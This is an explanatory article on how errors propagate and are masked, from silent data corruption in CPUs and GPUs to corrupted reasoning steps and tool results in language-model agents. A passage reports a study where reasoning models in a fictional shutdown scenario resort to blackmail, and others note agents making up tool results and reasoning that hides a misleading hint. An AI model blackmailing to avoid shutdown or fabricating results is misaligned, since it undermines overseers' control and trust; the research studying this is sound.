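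The share of the queue that matters can be estimated without following every bit, because the average number of instructions in a queue equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long they stay. In the compression program bzip2, 0.55 instructions that mattered entered the queue per clock cycle and stayed for 22 cycles, so on average about 12 of the 64 entries mattered, or 19%. The estimate also averaged 19% over all the programs, below the detailed figure of 28%, because it leaves out bits that matter within otherwise useless instructions. For example, a flip in the operation code of a filler instruction can turn it into a real instruction and change the output.

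The failure rate of a structure is its raw fault rate multiplied by its AVF. Engineers measure both rates in FIT, the number of failures in a billion hours. At 0.001 FIT per bit, the low end of the estimates at the time, the queue's 6,400 bits have a raw fault rate of 6.4 FIT and a failure rate of 1.8 FIT. The queue's effective node count is 1,792, meaning that it fails as often as 1,792 bits in which every flip causes an error. One such queue would cause an error about once in 64,000 years, but 100,000 of them would cause one every seven or eight months.

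Designers can add up the FIT rates of a chip's parts and compare the total with a reliability target. IBM's goal of 1,000 years between silent errors corresponds to 114 FIT. The 2003 study assumes a chip with 200,000 exposed bits, which together have a rate of 200 FIT before masking. To meet IBM's goal, designers would have to protect 43% of those bits if every flip mattered, but none if fewer than 57% of flips did (an average AVF below 57%). The study projected that by 2005, with more bits per chip, they would have to protect 80% of the bits if every flip mattered and none if one in ten did.

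The budget also indicates which bits to protect first. Protecting 1,000 bits in the queue removes about three times as much risk as protecting 1,000 bits in the execution units, if the raw fault rate per bit is the same. But a parity check detects a flip whether or not the instruction it guards will matter, so it may stop a program over a flip that would have been harmless. With parity on the queue, between 28% and 70% of flips could stop the program, compared with the 28% that would have corrupted it without parity. That may still be a good trade because a crash does much less harm than a silent error.

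These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers counted every bit as important unless they could show otherwise. The calculation also assumes that flips occur at random and evenly, which holds for cosmic rays but not for a processor with a manufacturing defect.

### Defective cores repeat their mistakes

Facebook (now Meta) published a case in 2021 that the blog post *Unreliability At Scale* (2021) quotes. A program that decompressed files calculated each file's size and skipped any file whose size was zero. It calculated a size of zero for some files that weren't empty, so they went missing from the database. Engineers traced the problem to one machine, whose logs showed nothing wrong, and then to core 59, one of the processor's independent calculating units. That core always gave 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1^53, which is 156, but correctly gave 142 for 1.1^52. To find the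 cause, the engineers had to cut a test case of 430,000 lines down to 60 lines of machine-level code. Facebook said that it had identified hundreds of processors with silent errors.

Google had the same problem after a correct change to a basic software library made its servers use some rare instructions more heavily. A few machines then kept producing wrong results. Govindaraju (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, calls such cores "mercurial" and notes that small code changes can greatly affect their reliability. Google's engineers, quoted in *Unreliability At Scale*, report a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines, about the rate that Facebook reported.

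Meta (2025) reported a similar pattern in the chips that run AI models, with silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices and soft errors at one per million. It gave no period for either figure. At one defective device per thousand, a cluster of 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs) would contain about 16 defective ones, and the chance of it having none would be about one in nine million.

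A soft error is momentary and probably won't recur in the same place, but a defective core has an error rate of nearly zero for most inputs and 100% for a few. Repeating a calculation on the same core with one of those few inputs gives the same wrong answer each time, so a vote among the repeats selects it. One of Google's cores made a consistent encryption mistake that cancelled out when the same core decrypted the text. Checking the encryption on that core didn't reveal the error because the same defect affected the check, but decrypting the text on any other core produced gibberish.

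Defects also tend to corrupt more than one bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes three million simulator-hours of injecting faults into the individual gates of a data-centre GPU model. It maps patterns in which several bits flip at once and errors line up across a warp, a group of threads that the GPU runs in step. Experiments that flip one random bit at a time don't reproduce these patterns.

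The companies cannot test every possible input, so they test samples. Meta's Fleetscanner runs directed tests on machines that are out of service for maintenance, and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work. Meta (2022) found that 15 days of tests during normal work caught 70% of the corruptions that maintenance tests might take six months to find, but that only maintenance tests could find the other 30%. *SiliFuzz* (2021) describes a program that generates test inputs to exercise as much as possible of a software simulator of the processor. Engineers then run these inputs on many machines and look for cores that give different results.

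Chips wear out, so passing a test once is not enough. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from a cluster that ByteDance used to train language models. Many of the errors appeared only with age, and a GPU could pass general stress tests but fail on particular training data. The usual synthetic tests missed over 60% of the defective devices. The share they missed would be lower among all defective GPUs if routine screening had already removed the ones that such tests catch easily.

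### Which bits matter in a language model

A language model stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, called weights, often in a 16-bit format. One bit gives the sign, five bits (the exponent) set the scale, and ten bits (the fraction) give the digits. The table shows how flipping a bit changes a weight of 0.5.

| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
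| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0.002 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |

Of the 16 possible flips, 15 leave a number between −0.5 and 1. The other multiplies the weight by 65,536, as it does for nearly any weight smaller than 1. If the weight is 1.5, the same flip gives "not a number" (NaN), a marker for an invalid result that spreads to every sum it enters.

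Experiments agree with this arithmetic. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injected faults into running language models and found that particular exponent bits account for most of the damage in the 16-bit format. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) flipped bits in the 32-bit values that GPU instructions handle, at every fourth position from 0 to 28 and at positions 30 and 31. Flips in bits 0 to 12 were almost harmless. In bits 16 to 28, between 17% and 33.4% of flips led to a detected error, but few silently changed the answer, probably because many of these values are memory addresses and a wrong address often crashes the program. Bits 30 and 31, the highest exponent bit and the sign bit of a 32-bit floating-point number, were the most sensitive.

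The same study found that shift, address and some logic instructions were the most vulnerable but rarely occur when a language model runs. Their contribution to failures, like the failure rate of a processor structure, depends on both how often they are exposed to errors and how often those errors matter.

The effect of an error also depends on where in the network it occurs. *ReaLM* (2025) reports that earlier layers were somewhat more vulnerable than later ones, but that vulnerability varied much more between kinds of component. In the models OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B, the sensitive components were those that feed into a normalization layer, which rescales a list of numbers by their overall size. If a list has 4,096 values of about 1 and a flip turns one of them into 32,768, the overall size rises to about 512, so rescaling leaves the other 4,095 values at about 1/512 of what they should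 be.

The resilient components were still vulnerable to a moderate number of medium-sized errors, which severely reduced the model's performance. A few large errors or frequent small ones did little harm. Beyond a certain size, larger errors did no more harm, because the hardware converts results back into a limited range of values.

A flip in a stored weight lasts longer than a flip in one calculation, because the model reuses the weight for every word it generates until the system loads a fresh copy. The rate of flips per bit therefore has to be very low. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, and if one in a billion were flipped, about seven weights would have a flipped top exponent bit. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026), which studies multiple flips in a model's weights, lists incoherent text, drifting meaning and abrupt failures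 as possible results.

Protecting every computation takes a lot of resources, so designers choose which ones to protect. Meta describes a parameter vulnerability factor that applies the idea of the AVF to the layers of a model, so that engineers can place vulnerable layers on better-protected hardware and leave resilient ones unprotected. *Not All Errors Are Equal* proposes using a checksum only for layers whose output is the same length as their input or shorter, because layers that expand the data tend to dampen errors. The usual checksum for a matrix multiplication adds up each column of the first matrix, multiplies those sums by the second matrix, and compares the result with the column sums of the product. If the first matrix has 1,000 rows, the check adds about 0.1% more multiplications, plus the additions for the column sums.

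### Errors during training

Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs working in step. Each calculates a gradient, the direction in which the weights should change, from its own share of the data, and the system averages the gradients before updating every copy of the model. Averaging dilutes an error, but may not dilute it enough. If one GPU out of 16,000 produces a value 65,536 times too large and the others are correct, the average is about five times the correct value.

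An error that produces NaN is visible because it spreads through the whole cluster and halts the run, although Meta notes that the few calculations that started it can be hard to find. A wrong gradient within the normal range triggers no such failure. Training seems to continue while the model stops improving, and the effect can take weeks or months to show.

The initial size of an error is a poor guide to the damage it does. *TrainSDC* (2026) found that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting harm, even if they looked smaller at first. The paper's proposed protection kept results close to those of a fault-free run when faults were sparse, and training still converged when faults were dense enough to make unprotected training diverge.

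Silent errors are now routine in large training runs. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions to them in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated one every week or two while training Gemini. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, using a detector that slowed training by 0.86%. This is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every five days on 16,000 GPUs. Meta's rate was one per 3.5 million GPU-hours if the whole cluster ran throughout. Both counts include only errors that someone noticed. Even so, the rate Lei and colleagues found is about 510 FIT per GPU, more than four times IBM's old budget for a complete system.

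### What masking costs

Masking makes wrong answers rarer but their causes harder to find. If a node errs in one run in 100 and has a criticality of 0.01, the output is wrong in one run in 10,000. An engineer who reruns the whole program and checks only the output then needs about 10,000 runs to see the fault again, compared with 100 if the criticality were 1. The lower criticality produces 100 times fewer failures, but each takes 100 times as many reruns, so tracing every failure this way takes the same total effort.

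Checking intermediate results avoids most of this extra work, because the error is visible there before anything masks it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 GPUs in which engineers found silent errors only by evaluating the model, and often had to investigate them by hand. They built a tool that repeats exactly the same training steps on single servers and compares the saved weights. Any difference points to a faulty server, even if it would not have changed the model's answers.

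Zheng and colleagues' tool, SDCHunter, replays the actual training work and data that preceded a failure. This suits defective GPUs because their errors depend on the data, and the tool has resolved 40 incidents at ByteDance. A replay will not reproduce a soft error, but in that case there is no hardware to replace. Meta also checks machines by running a few steps of a known training job, but this only tests the values in that job, so a GPU can pass and still make mistakes on the next batch of data.

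## Corrupting subanswers to see whether the final answer changes

Researchers can test how much one subanswer or reasoning step matters by replacing it, letting the language model regenerate everything after it, and checking whether the final answer changes. This method, called counterfactual substitution, is similar to flipping a stored bit and looking at the output. It comes close to measuring criticality directly, but a changed answer can mean several different things.

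### The 2023 experiment

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reaches its answer. They hoped that people could check a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning, which only works if the answer depends on that reasoning.

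They compared three ways of answering a question. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in a single text. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them one by one, also in a single text. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question, and a final call receives the original question and all the subquestions and subanswers. Factored decomposition is a small decomposition tree of the kind Ought proposed.

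The model had the same base model as Claude 1.3. The team used 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets: HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts, filtered to those with yes-or-no answers), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions with unstated intermediate steps), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

To corrupt a piece of reasoning, they picked a step at random and had the same model, in a separate context, rewrite it with a mistake. The model then regenerated the later steps and answered the question again. They did this for three steps per piece of reasoning. One question asked whether Bright Eyes and Disturbed are both American rock bands. The corrupted step described Disturbed as a British hip-hop band, and the answer changed from yes to no.

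| Method | Correct without corruption | Answer changed after corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 28.7% |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% |

The methods ranked in the same order on all four question sets. The model is long obsolete, so these percentages are now only of historical interest, but they are still hard to interpret.

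### Using a subanswer and being robust to it

A changed answer shows that the model used the corrupted step. Radhakrishnan and colleagues counted this as a success because they were looking for faithful reasoning. It is a failure for anyone who wants a reliable root answer, because a wrong subanswer changed the result. Factored decomposition was the most faithful method, and chain of thought was the most robust to corrupted steps.

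An unchanged answer is just as ambiguous. One question asked what it means if a shoe changes form at a certain heat level, and the right choice was its melting range. The corrupted subanswer ruled this out, but the model then added a subquestion whose answer was "The melting range, or none of these", and the final call picked the right choice. This error was recoverable, since a later step partly corrected it. In another case, the corrupted subanswer was that skunks cannot smell anything. This error was inconsequential, because another subanswer still included the right choice, that other animals avoid skunks. A third possibility is that the model could answer without its reasoning and ignored it. This may be why corruption had much less effect on the elementary science questions.

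The team judged that over two thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer. They concluded that their figures understate how much the model relies on its reasoning, since the errors in the remaining samples may not have called for a different answer. But if the two-thirds share holds for every method, at most 14% of the errors that should have changed the answer did so with chain of thought, and at most 50% with factored decomposition.

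A reliable tree would use right subanswers and reject wrong ones, so the accuracy gained from reasoning matters as well as the harm from corrupting it. With worked examples but no reasoning, the model answered 79.7% of questions correctly. Chain of thought raised this by 6.3 points and factored decomposition by only 2.1, although corrupted steps changed the final answer more than three times as often with factored decomposition.

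Answering subquestions in separate contexts blocks some errors. When the user's question included a wrong suggested answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 points with chain of thought, 29.1 with chain-of-thought decomposition and 9.2 with factored decomposition. In factored decomposition, the calls that answer subquestions never see the suggestion, so it can't mislead them directly. The same isolation may explain why wrong subanswers do more damage there, since no other step has the context needed to detect them.

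A changed answer is also not necessarily wrong. On a yes-or-no question, any change to a wrong answer makes it right. Factored decomposition was right on 83% of the HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions. If corruption changed 33.6% of the answers on these sets, and changed right and wrong answers at the same rate, 17% of the changes would be improvements. Accuracy would then fall by about 22 percentage points, not 33.6.

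### Comparing distributions of answers

A model that picks its words partly at random can give a different answer on a second attempt even if nothing has been corrupted. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared distributions of answers. It used ten difficult mathematics problems that a reasoning model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem it took one right and one wrong solution, averaging 144 sentences.

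To test a sentence S_i, they generated 100 continuations that kept it. They also generated 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence T_i in its place and carried on from there. If A is the final answer with the original sentence and A′ the answer with a new one, the counterfactual importance of the sentence is

importance(S_i) = D_KL[p(A′ | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A)].

The condition T_i ≉ S_i limits the comparison to new sentences with a different meaning, which the researchers identified with a program that scores the similarity of two sentences. Without it, many replacements would merely rephrase the original and hide its effect. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

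D_KL[p ‖ q] = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers a.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model is right 90% of the time if it keeps the sentence but 50% of the time if it replaces it. The sentence's importance is then 0.51. If the model is instead right 10% of the time with the sentence, the importance is still 0.51. Importance measures how much a sentence affects the answer, but not whether it makes the model more or less likely to be right.

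Sentences that plan, express doubt or go back on an earlier step mattered most, and those that recall facts or carry out calculations mattered less. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, found that calculations mattered most. The new method gives them less weight because a plan often determines which calculations follow, so the model will usually redo one that is removed.

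One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits with four binary digits each make 20, but the right answer is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In a solution like this, the important sentence is one where the model decides to check the count another way, and the arithmetic of the check is routine.

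This resembles the finding that flipping a decision in a running program did more harm than adding one to a number, and it suggests that how a problem is split may matter more than the answers at the leaves. But the evidence comes from 20 solutions by one model to problems that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. On a problem that a model always solves, every sentence would have an importance close to zero.

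### When removed content comes back

Replacing a sentence once may not remove its content, because the model can make the same point later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) regenerated the text from each sentence onwards and looked for the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the two were similar enough, they regenerated the text again from that point, and continued until nothing similar appeared. The number of rounds the content survived is the original sentence's resilience.

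They then measured importance using only the continuations in which the content never came back. They call this counterfactual++ importance:

importance++(S_i) = D_KL[p(A′ | T_j ≉ S_i for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)].

In a decomposition tree, resilience indicates whether an omission is recoverable. If a subanswer has high resilience, later steps will usually supply it when it is missing, so leaving it out once does little harm even if the root answer depends on it. Resilience doesn't show what happens when the subanswer is present but wrong, since later steps are less likely to work out a subanswer that has already been given.

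Macar and colleagues tested four reasoning models in a fictional scenario in which an AI system reads company emails and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. For each model they took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail. The ordinary measure gave all kinds of sentences roughly the same importance. Under the new measure, planning sentences stood out, while statements about the system's own survival hardly mattered. These statements disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. In an evenly balanced yes-or-no decision, 0.003 corresponds to a shift of about four percentage points. The researchers think the statements justify the decision after the fact, but they present the result as a failure to find an effect, not as proof that the models have no survival motive.

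They also applied the method to a model that decides whether to interview job applicants. Because there are only two outcomes, they could measure how much each sentence raises or lowers the probability of a yes. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" comes before a no 99% of the time, but it has almost no effect because the earlier reasoning has already determined the decision. A study that only looked at which steps appear in failed runs would wrongly identify it as a cause of failure.

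Testing one sentence at a time can miss an error that is spread across many. In another experiment, the prompt for a multiple-choice question mentioned that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions where this hint misled the model, the researchers chose a piece of reasoning that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish, 100 times for each length of opening. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. Each sentence may therefore have a criticality close to zero even though together they make the answer wrong, like the members of one large cut set.

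### Injecting wrong inputs into agents

More recent tests use agents, which are language models that call tools such as a database or a weather service. Each tool call is a node, and its result is a subanswer that the agent uses in later steps. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested agents by replacing one argument in their first tool call with a wrong but valid one before the call ran. An agent that asked for the weather in London might receive the weather in Manchester. For comparison, the same model also did the same task without the change. The tools were simulated, so a program could work out the right result for each task and check the agent's actions and answer against it.

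Changing the first call raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5% across 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models. This 22-point increase understates how much the first call matters, because more than half of the tasks went wrong even without the change. Of the 516 tasks that the agents completed correctly without the change, 286 (55.4%) went wrong with it. That share was 67.1% in runs where the changed call ran and no call failed for other reasons.

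The count of 286 includes about 20 runs whose root answer passed the check on its contents. The program marked these runs as wrong because the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. In 39 others the agent declined to answer, which is closer to a detected hardware error than to a silent one.

Two models were hardly affected, but not because they were robust. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs and often made up a result instead. Its error rate was about 95% with or without the change. A system that ignores its subanswers is unaffected by errors in them, so a robustness score means little without accuracy on clean runs.

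An earlier version of the study gave a probability of about 62% that a wrong argument reaches the final answer. Gurram withdrew the figure after finding that his calculation mostly selected runs in which the agent's own malformed call had failed, so the wrong value never took effect.

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* reports a much lower criticality. The researchers started from agent runs that had answered HotpotQA questions correctly, replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with working tools. Of the altered runs that they judged, 87.5% still reached the right answer, so the criticality was about 12.5%. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the type of change, compared with 71% to 78% for Llama-3.3-70B.

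The tasks probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. HotpotQA asks about published facts that a model may remember from training or find again with another search. Gurram's weather readings and patient records existed only in his simulation, so an agent could get the right value only by noticing the mistake and repeating the call, which the agents rarely did. How critical a subanswer is therefore depends on whether the parent has another source for the same information.

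In 54.8% of the judged HotpotQA runs, the agent reached the right answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. An observer can't tell whether it rejected the evidence or never needed it. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that two runs with the same injected fault can also end in a wrong answer for different reasons. In one, a later tool call showed the agent that the earlier value was wrong and it missed its chance to recover, while in the other it had no evidence to act on.

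Across 1,920 trials with six models, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents reported a problem 91.3% of the time when a tool returned an error message, but only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where there was none. If they raise false alarms at the same rate when there is a fault, they actually detect about 88% of the error messages and 44% of the wrong values. Prompting the agents to check after each call did not close the gap.

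*More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found a similar contrast among agents' own mistakes. Agents often corrected a wrong choice of tool quickly, but tended to trust the result when they had passed a wrong value to the right tool. Larger models coped better with wrong parameter names, but hardly better with wrong values.

### Parents that may correct their children

Some systems let a parent repair a subanswer. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which one subproblem can refer to the solution of another. When the model merges the solutions, its prompt allows it to fix any mistakes it finds in them.

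This is useful when a reference between subproblems breaks. One call may then be told to reverse a list without being given the list. The merging step can detect that the result makes no sense, and because its prompt also describes the parent problem, it can do the missing work itself. Less obvious mistakes are harder to catch. On a task that joins one letter from each word in a list, the researchers found that errors in subproblems often carried over into the parent's solution.

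Decomposition helps most on long tasks, where a parent is least able to repair its children's errors. A parent that joins two lists of three words can easily redo both subproblems, but one that joins two lists of 50 words would have to do the long task that the split was meant to avoid. In experiments with Llama 3 70B, decomposition was no better than answering directly on short lists. It became better only somewhere between 10 and 50 words, depending on the examples in the prompt.

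The separately measured accuracies of splitting, solving and merging don't give the repair rate r in the formula c = s(1 − r). Researchers could estimate r by inserting wrong solutions and running the merging step both with and without permission to fix them. The share of wrong results without permission estimates s, and the share with permission estimates c. If these were 80% and 60%, r would be 25%. Researchers would also need to run the step with permission on correct solutions, to see how often it damages them.

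### What it takes to estimate criticality

The experiments have to use questions with known right answers so that researchers can tell whether a changed answer became wrong. Asking other models to grade the answers is a poor substitute. On the pairs of runs where Gurram's program measured an increase of 22 points in the error rate, the increase was only 2.5 points when a panel of three language models did the grading, mainly because the panel marked most answers wrong in both conditions. Scoring answers by the words they shared with the expected answer made the injected errors appear to improve the results by 3.2 points, since an answer about the wrong city can still contain many of the expected words. The answer key needs checking too, because in 38% of the tasks that the program could check, the tool calls listed as correct in the benchmark's files contradicted the question.

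The inserted errors also have to resemble the ones the node really makes. Injecting an error message would make agents look better at recovering than they are, because they notice error messages far more often than plausible wrong values. Macar and colleagues found that sentences written by hand or copied from elsewhere had little effect on whether a model chose blackmail, whereas sentences the model itself had produced at that point sometimes stopped the blackmail altogether. The model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of its own. On mathematics problems the pattern reversed, and it ignored 9.2% of the handwritten sentences and 32.3% of its own, so there is no simple correction for artificial errors. A better approach is to run the node many times, keep its wrong subanswers, and insert each as often as it occurs.

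Finally, researchers need enough runs to separate the effect of the error from random variation. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two runs without any fault agreed only 63.3% of the time. If b is the share of runs that come out differently without a corruption, and h is the share that do so with one, the share of differences that the corruption itself causes is

c = (h − b)/(1 − b),

provided that the two effects are independent. Removing a tool reduced agreement to 39.9%. This gives h = 60.1% and b = 36.7%, so c is about 37%. For criticality, b and h should count only right answers that become wrong. Random variation probably inflates Gurram's 55.4% as well. Two identical runs of one of his models, GPT-4o-mini, disagreed on about 15% of results. If 15% of right answers would have become wrong anyway, the criticality falls to about 48%.

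Measuring a single node this way can take many runs. Suppose 10% of right answers become wrong when the model only regenerates the later steps, and 15% when one node is also corrupted. Researchers would need about 680 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If corruption raised the share only to 11%, they would need about 15,000 of each.

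The effective node count takes far fewer runs to estimate, because it only requires the average criticality. Researchers can corrupt one randomly chosen node in each run. If a tree has 1,000 nodes with an average criticality of 12%, and random variation is negligible, 1,000 runs would give an estimate of 120, give or take about 20. These runs wouldn't show which nodes to check first, but a few thousand would be enough to estimate separate averages for splits, leaves and merging steps.

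## Replaying failed agent runs to find the decisive error

Corrupting a subanswer shows how a run that was going well can fail. After a real failure, developers instead have a long log with several mistakes and a wrong final answer, and they need to know which mistake to fix. Researchers call this failure attribution. Developers can read the log and judge, or they can use counterfactual replay, which means changing one step and replaying the run from there to see whether it now succeeds.

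### What makes an error decisive

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that most of this work uses. An error is decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded with that error alone corrected. In symbols, let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for a run that succeeds. Let τ be the recorded run, and τ_t the same run with a correct action in place of the mistake at step t. The mistake is decisive if

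Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ_t) = 0.

If a run has several decisive errors, the researchers blame the earliest.

Under the definition of a decisive error, step t is corrected, the earlier steps stay as they were, and the later steps are adjusted so that they are correct. Taken literally, this makes almost every mistake decisive, because a run in which everything from step t onwards is right will nearly always succeed. The earliest decisive error would then be the first mistake, even if the agents later repaired it. People who label failures by hand therefore have to judge which mistake caused the failure. A replay avoids this problem by letting the same agents, as fallible as before, continue from the corrected step. The result is a success rate instead of a yes or no.

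### Human labels and model guesses

Who&When, the benchmark introduced with the definition, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each run, several language-model agents with different roles work on one task, a real-world question from one of two existing benchmarks, GAIA and AssistantBench. A program assembled a separate system for each of 126 runs, which last at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and last between 5 and 130 steps. In Magentic-One, an agent called the Orchestrator makes plans and instructs other agents, such as WebSurfer, which operates a browser.

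Three experts divided up the runs and, for each one, recorded the responsible agent, the step and the reason. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, discussed those until everyone agreed, and then checked each other's work. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run.

The researchers then gave the same job to GPT-4o. It named the responsible agent most accurately when it read the whole log at once, getting 53.5% right. It found the step most accurately when it went through the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw, but it was still right only 14.2% of the time, compared with 11.6% for random guessing.

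The guesses were more useful in aggregate, because all three ways of prompting GPT-4o correctly picked WebSurfer as the Magentic-One agent with the most decisive errors. A count like this resembles Fussell-Vesely importance, which is a part's share of the total risk. It doesn't measure criticality, because an agent that makes many mistakes can cause the most failures even if only a small share of its mistakes are decisive.

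Scores had risen considerably by 2026. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven methods that were given only the failed run, without the right answer. On the short runs, the paper's own system, also called TRAJDEBUG, scored highest at 48.4%. On the Magentic-One runs, Claude Opus 4.6 with a simple prompt scored highest at 27.6%. The best methods in the original study scored 16.6% and 8.8% under the same condition.

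Some of the remaining errors may lie in the labels. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 29 of the Magentic-One runs and found the label doubtful in 14, for reasons that sometimes overlapped. In seven, it found no clear error at the labelled step. In nine, the system had abandoned one plan and tried another, so each attempt had its own point of failure. In five, the agents shared the blame. For example, the Orchestrator told WebSurfer to click on a control that didn't exist, and WebSurfer clicked on something unrelated without reporting the problem. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the doubtful ones.

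### Following each error to its effect

Finding the decisive error is hard partly because failed runs contain so many others. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs, which yielded 381 errors, or 7.6 per run. One error in each run was already labeled critical, meaning the earliest decisive error. Of the other 331, the agents repaired 205 (62%). Another 22 (7%) went unrepaired but had no effect. For example, an agent counted two search results instead of four, but nothing later depended on the number. The remaining 104 (31%) lasted until the end of the run.

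About three errors per run, including the critical one, were therefore still doing damage at the end. Many of the others are probably consequences of the critical error, like the descendants in the error trees that Jiang and colleagues drew for mathematical reasoning, but some may need separate repairs.

TRAJDEBUG traces each error from the step that introduced it to its effect on the outcome. A language model may flag a step only if it can quote both the mistaken statement and the instruction, tool result or earlier statement that contradicts it. The system then groups mistaken statements that conflict with the same instruction, result or earlier statement. For example, if an agent misreads an instruction and repeats the mistake in its plan, action and final check, this counts as one error.

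The model then decides whether the agent corrected each error and whether the error affected the outcome. An error can affect the outcome through an irreversible action, such as submitting a wrong order, or by persisting in later steps or in the result. TRAJDEBUG also keeps a corrected error on the list if the agent corrected it only after more than half of the run, since the agent may then have had too few steps left to finish. The formula c = s(1 − r) omits this harm because it assumes that a repair takes no steps. Finally, the model chooses the critical step from the errors that affected the outcome.

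Qi and colleagues tested TRAJDEBUG on 486 newly labelled runs. On 400 customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, it found the labelled step 52.8% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well with a simple prompt (52.5%). On 86 programming runs, which averaged 120 steps, TRAJDEBUG scored 24.4% and the best simple prompt scored 17.4%. Without the stage that sorts errors by their effect, TRAJDEBUG's average over the two sets fell from 38.6% to 31.3%.

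### Editing the run to test a guess

Agreement with a label shows only that a model and some annotators interpreted a log the same way. Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer (short for "do, then verify"), tests the guess about which error was decisive.

DoVer first cuts the log into trials. A trial begins when the system makes a plan and ends when it makes a new one. For each trial, a language model guesses which step went wrong and why. Another prompt turns the guess into an edit to either the Orchestrator's plan or one of its instructions to another agent. DoVer then loads a saved copy of the system as it was just before that step, applies the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each edit and compares the new runs with the old one.

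A guess counts as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carried out the edit in at least two reruns but made little or no progress toward the answer. If they made clear progress without succeeding often enough, the guess is partly confirmed. A model judges progress by milestones in a human solution. The remaining cases are inconclusive, often because the agents didn't follow the edited instruction. The last set in the table of results consists of school mathematics problems and has no human solutions to measure progress against.

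| Tasks | Edits | Reruns that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench questions from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA questions from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other easy GAIA questions | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

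Over the first three sets, the tests confirmed 21% of the guesses and refuted 20%, and 53% were inconclusive. In one refuted case, which involved a question about a train's arrival time, the model guessed that WebSurfer had failed to find a data file, but WebSurfer had already opened it. The edit told WebSurfer to open the file again, which it did, and the run still failed.

In one inconclusive case, the edit required WebSurfer to jump to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for that. Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved how WebSurfer handled PDF files. After that, DoVer's edits solved three tasks that had been inconclusive.

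### Why a replay needs a control

Random variation makes some uncorrupted runs fail, and it can also make a failed run succeed without any fix. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, ran 200 web tasks on three multi-agent systems and collected 536 failures. Restarting the task up to three times gave an accepted answer for 6.9% of them. Successes were less stable than failures. When the researchers reran 54 successful runs three times each, 39 failed at least once, and just over half of these reruns failed.

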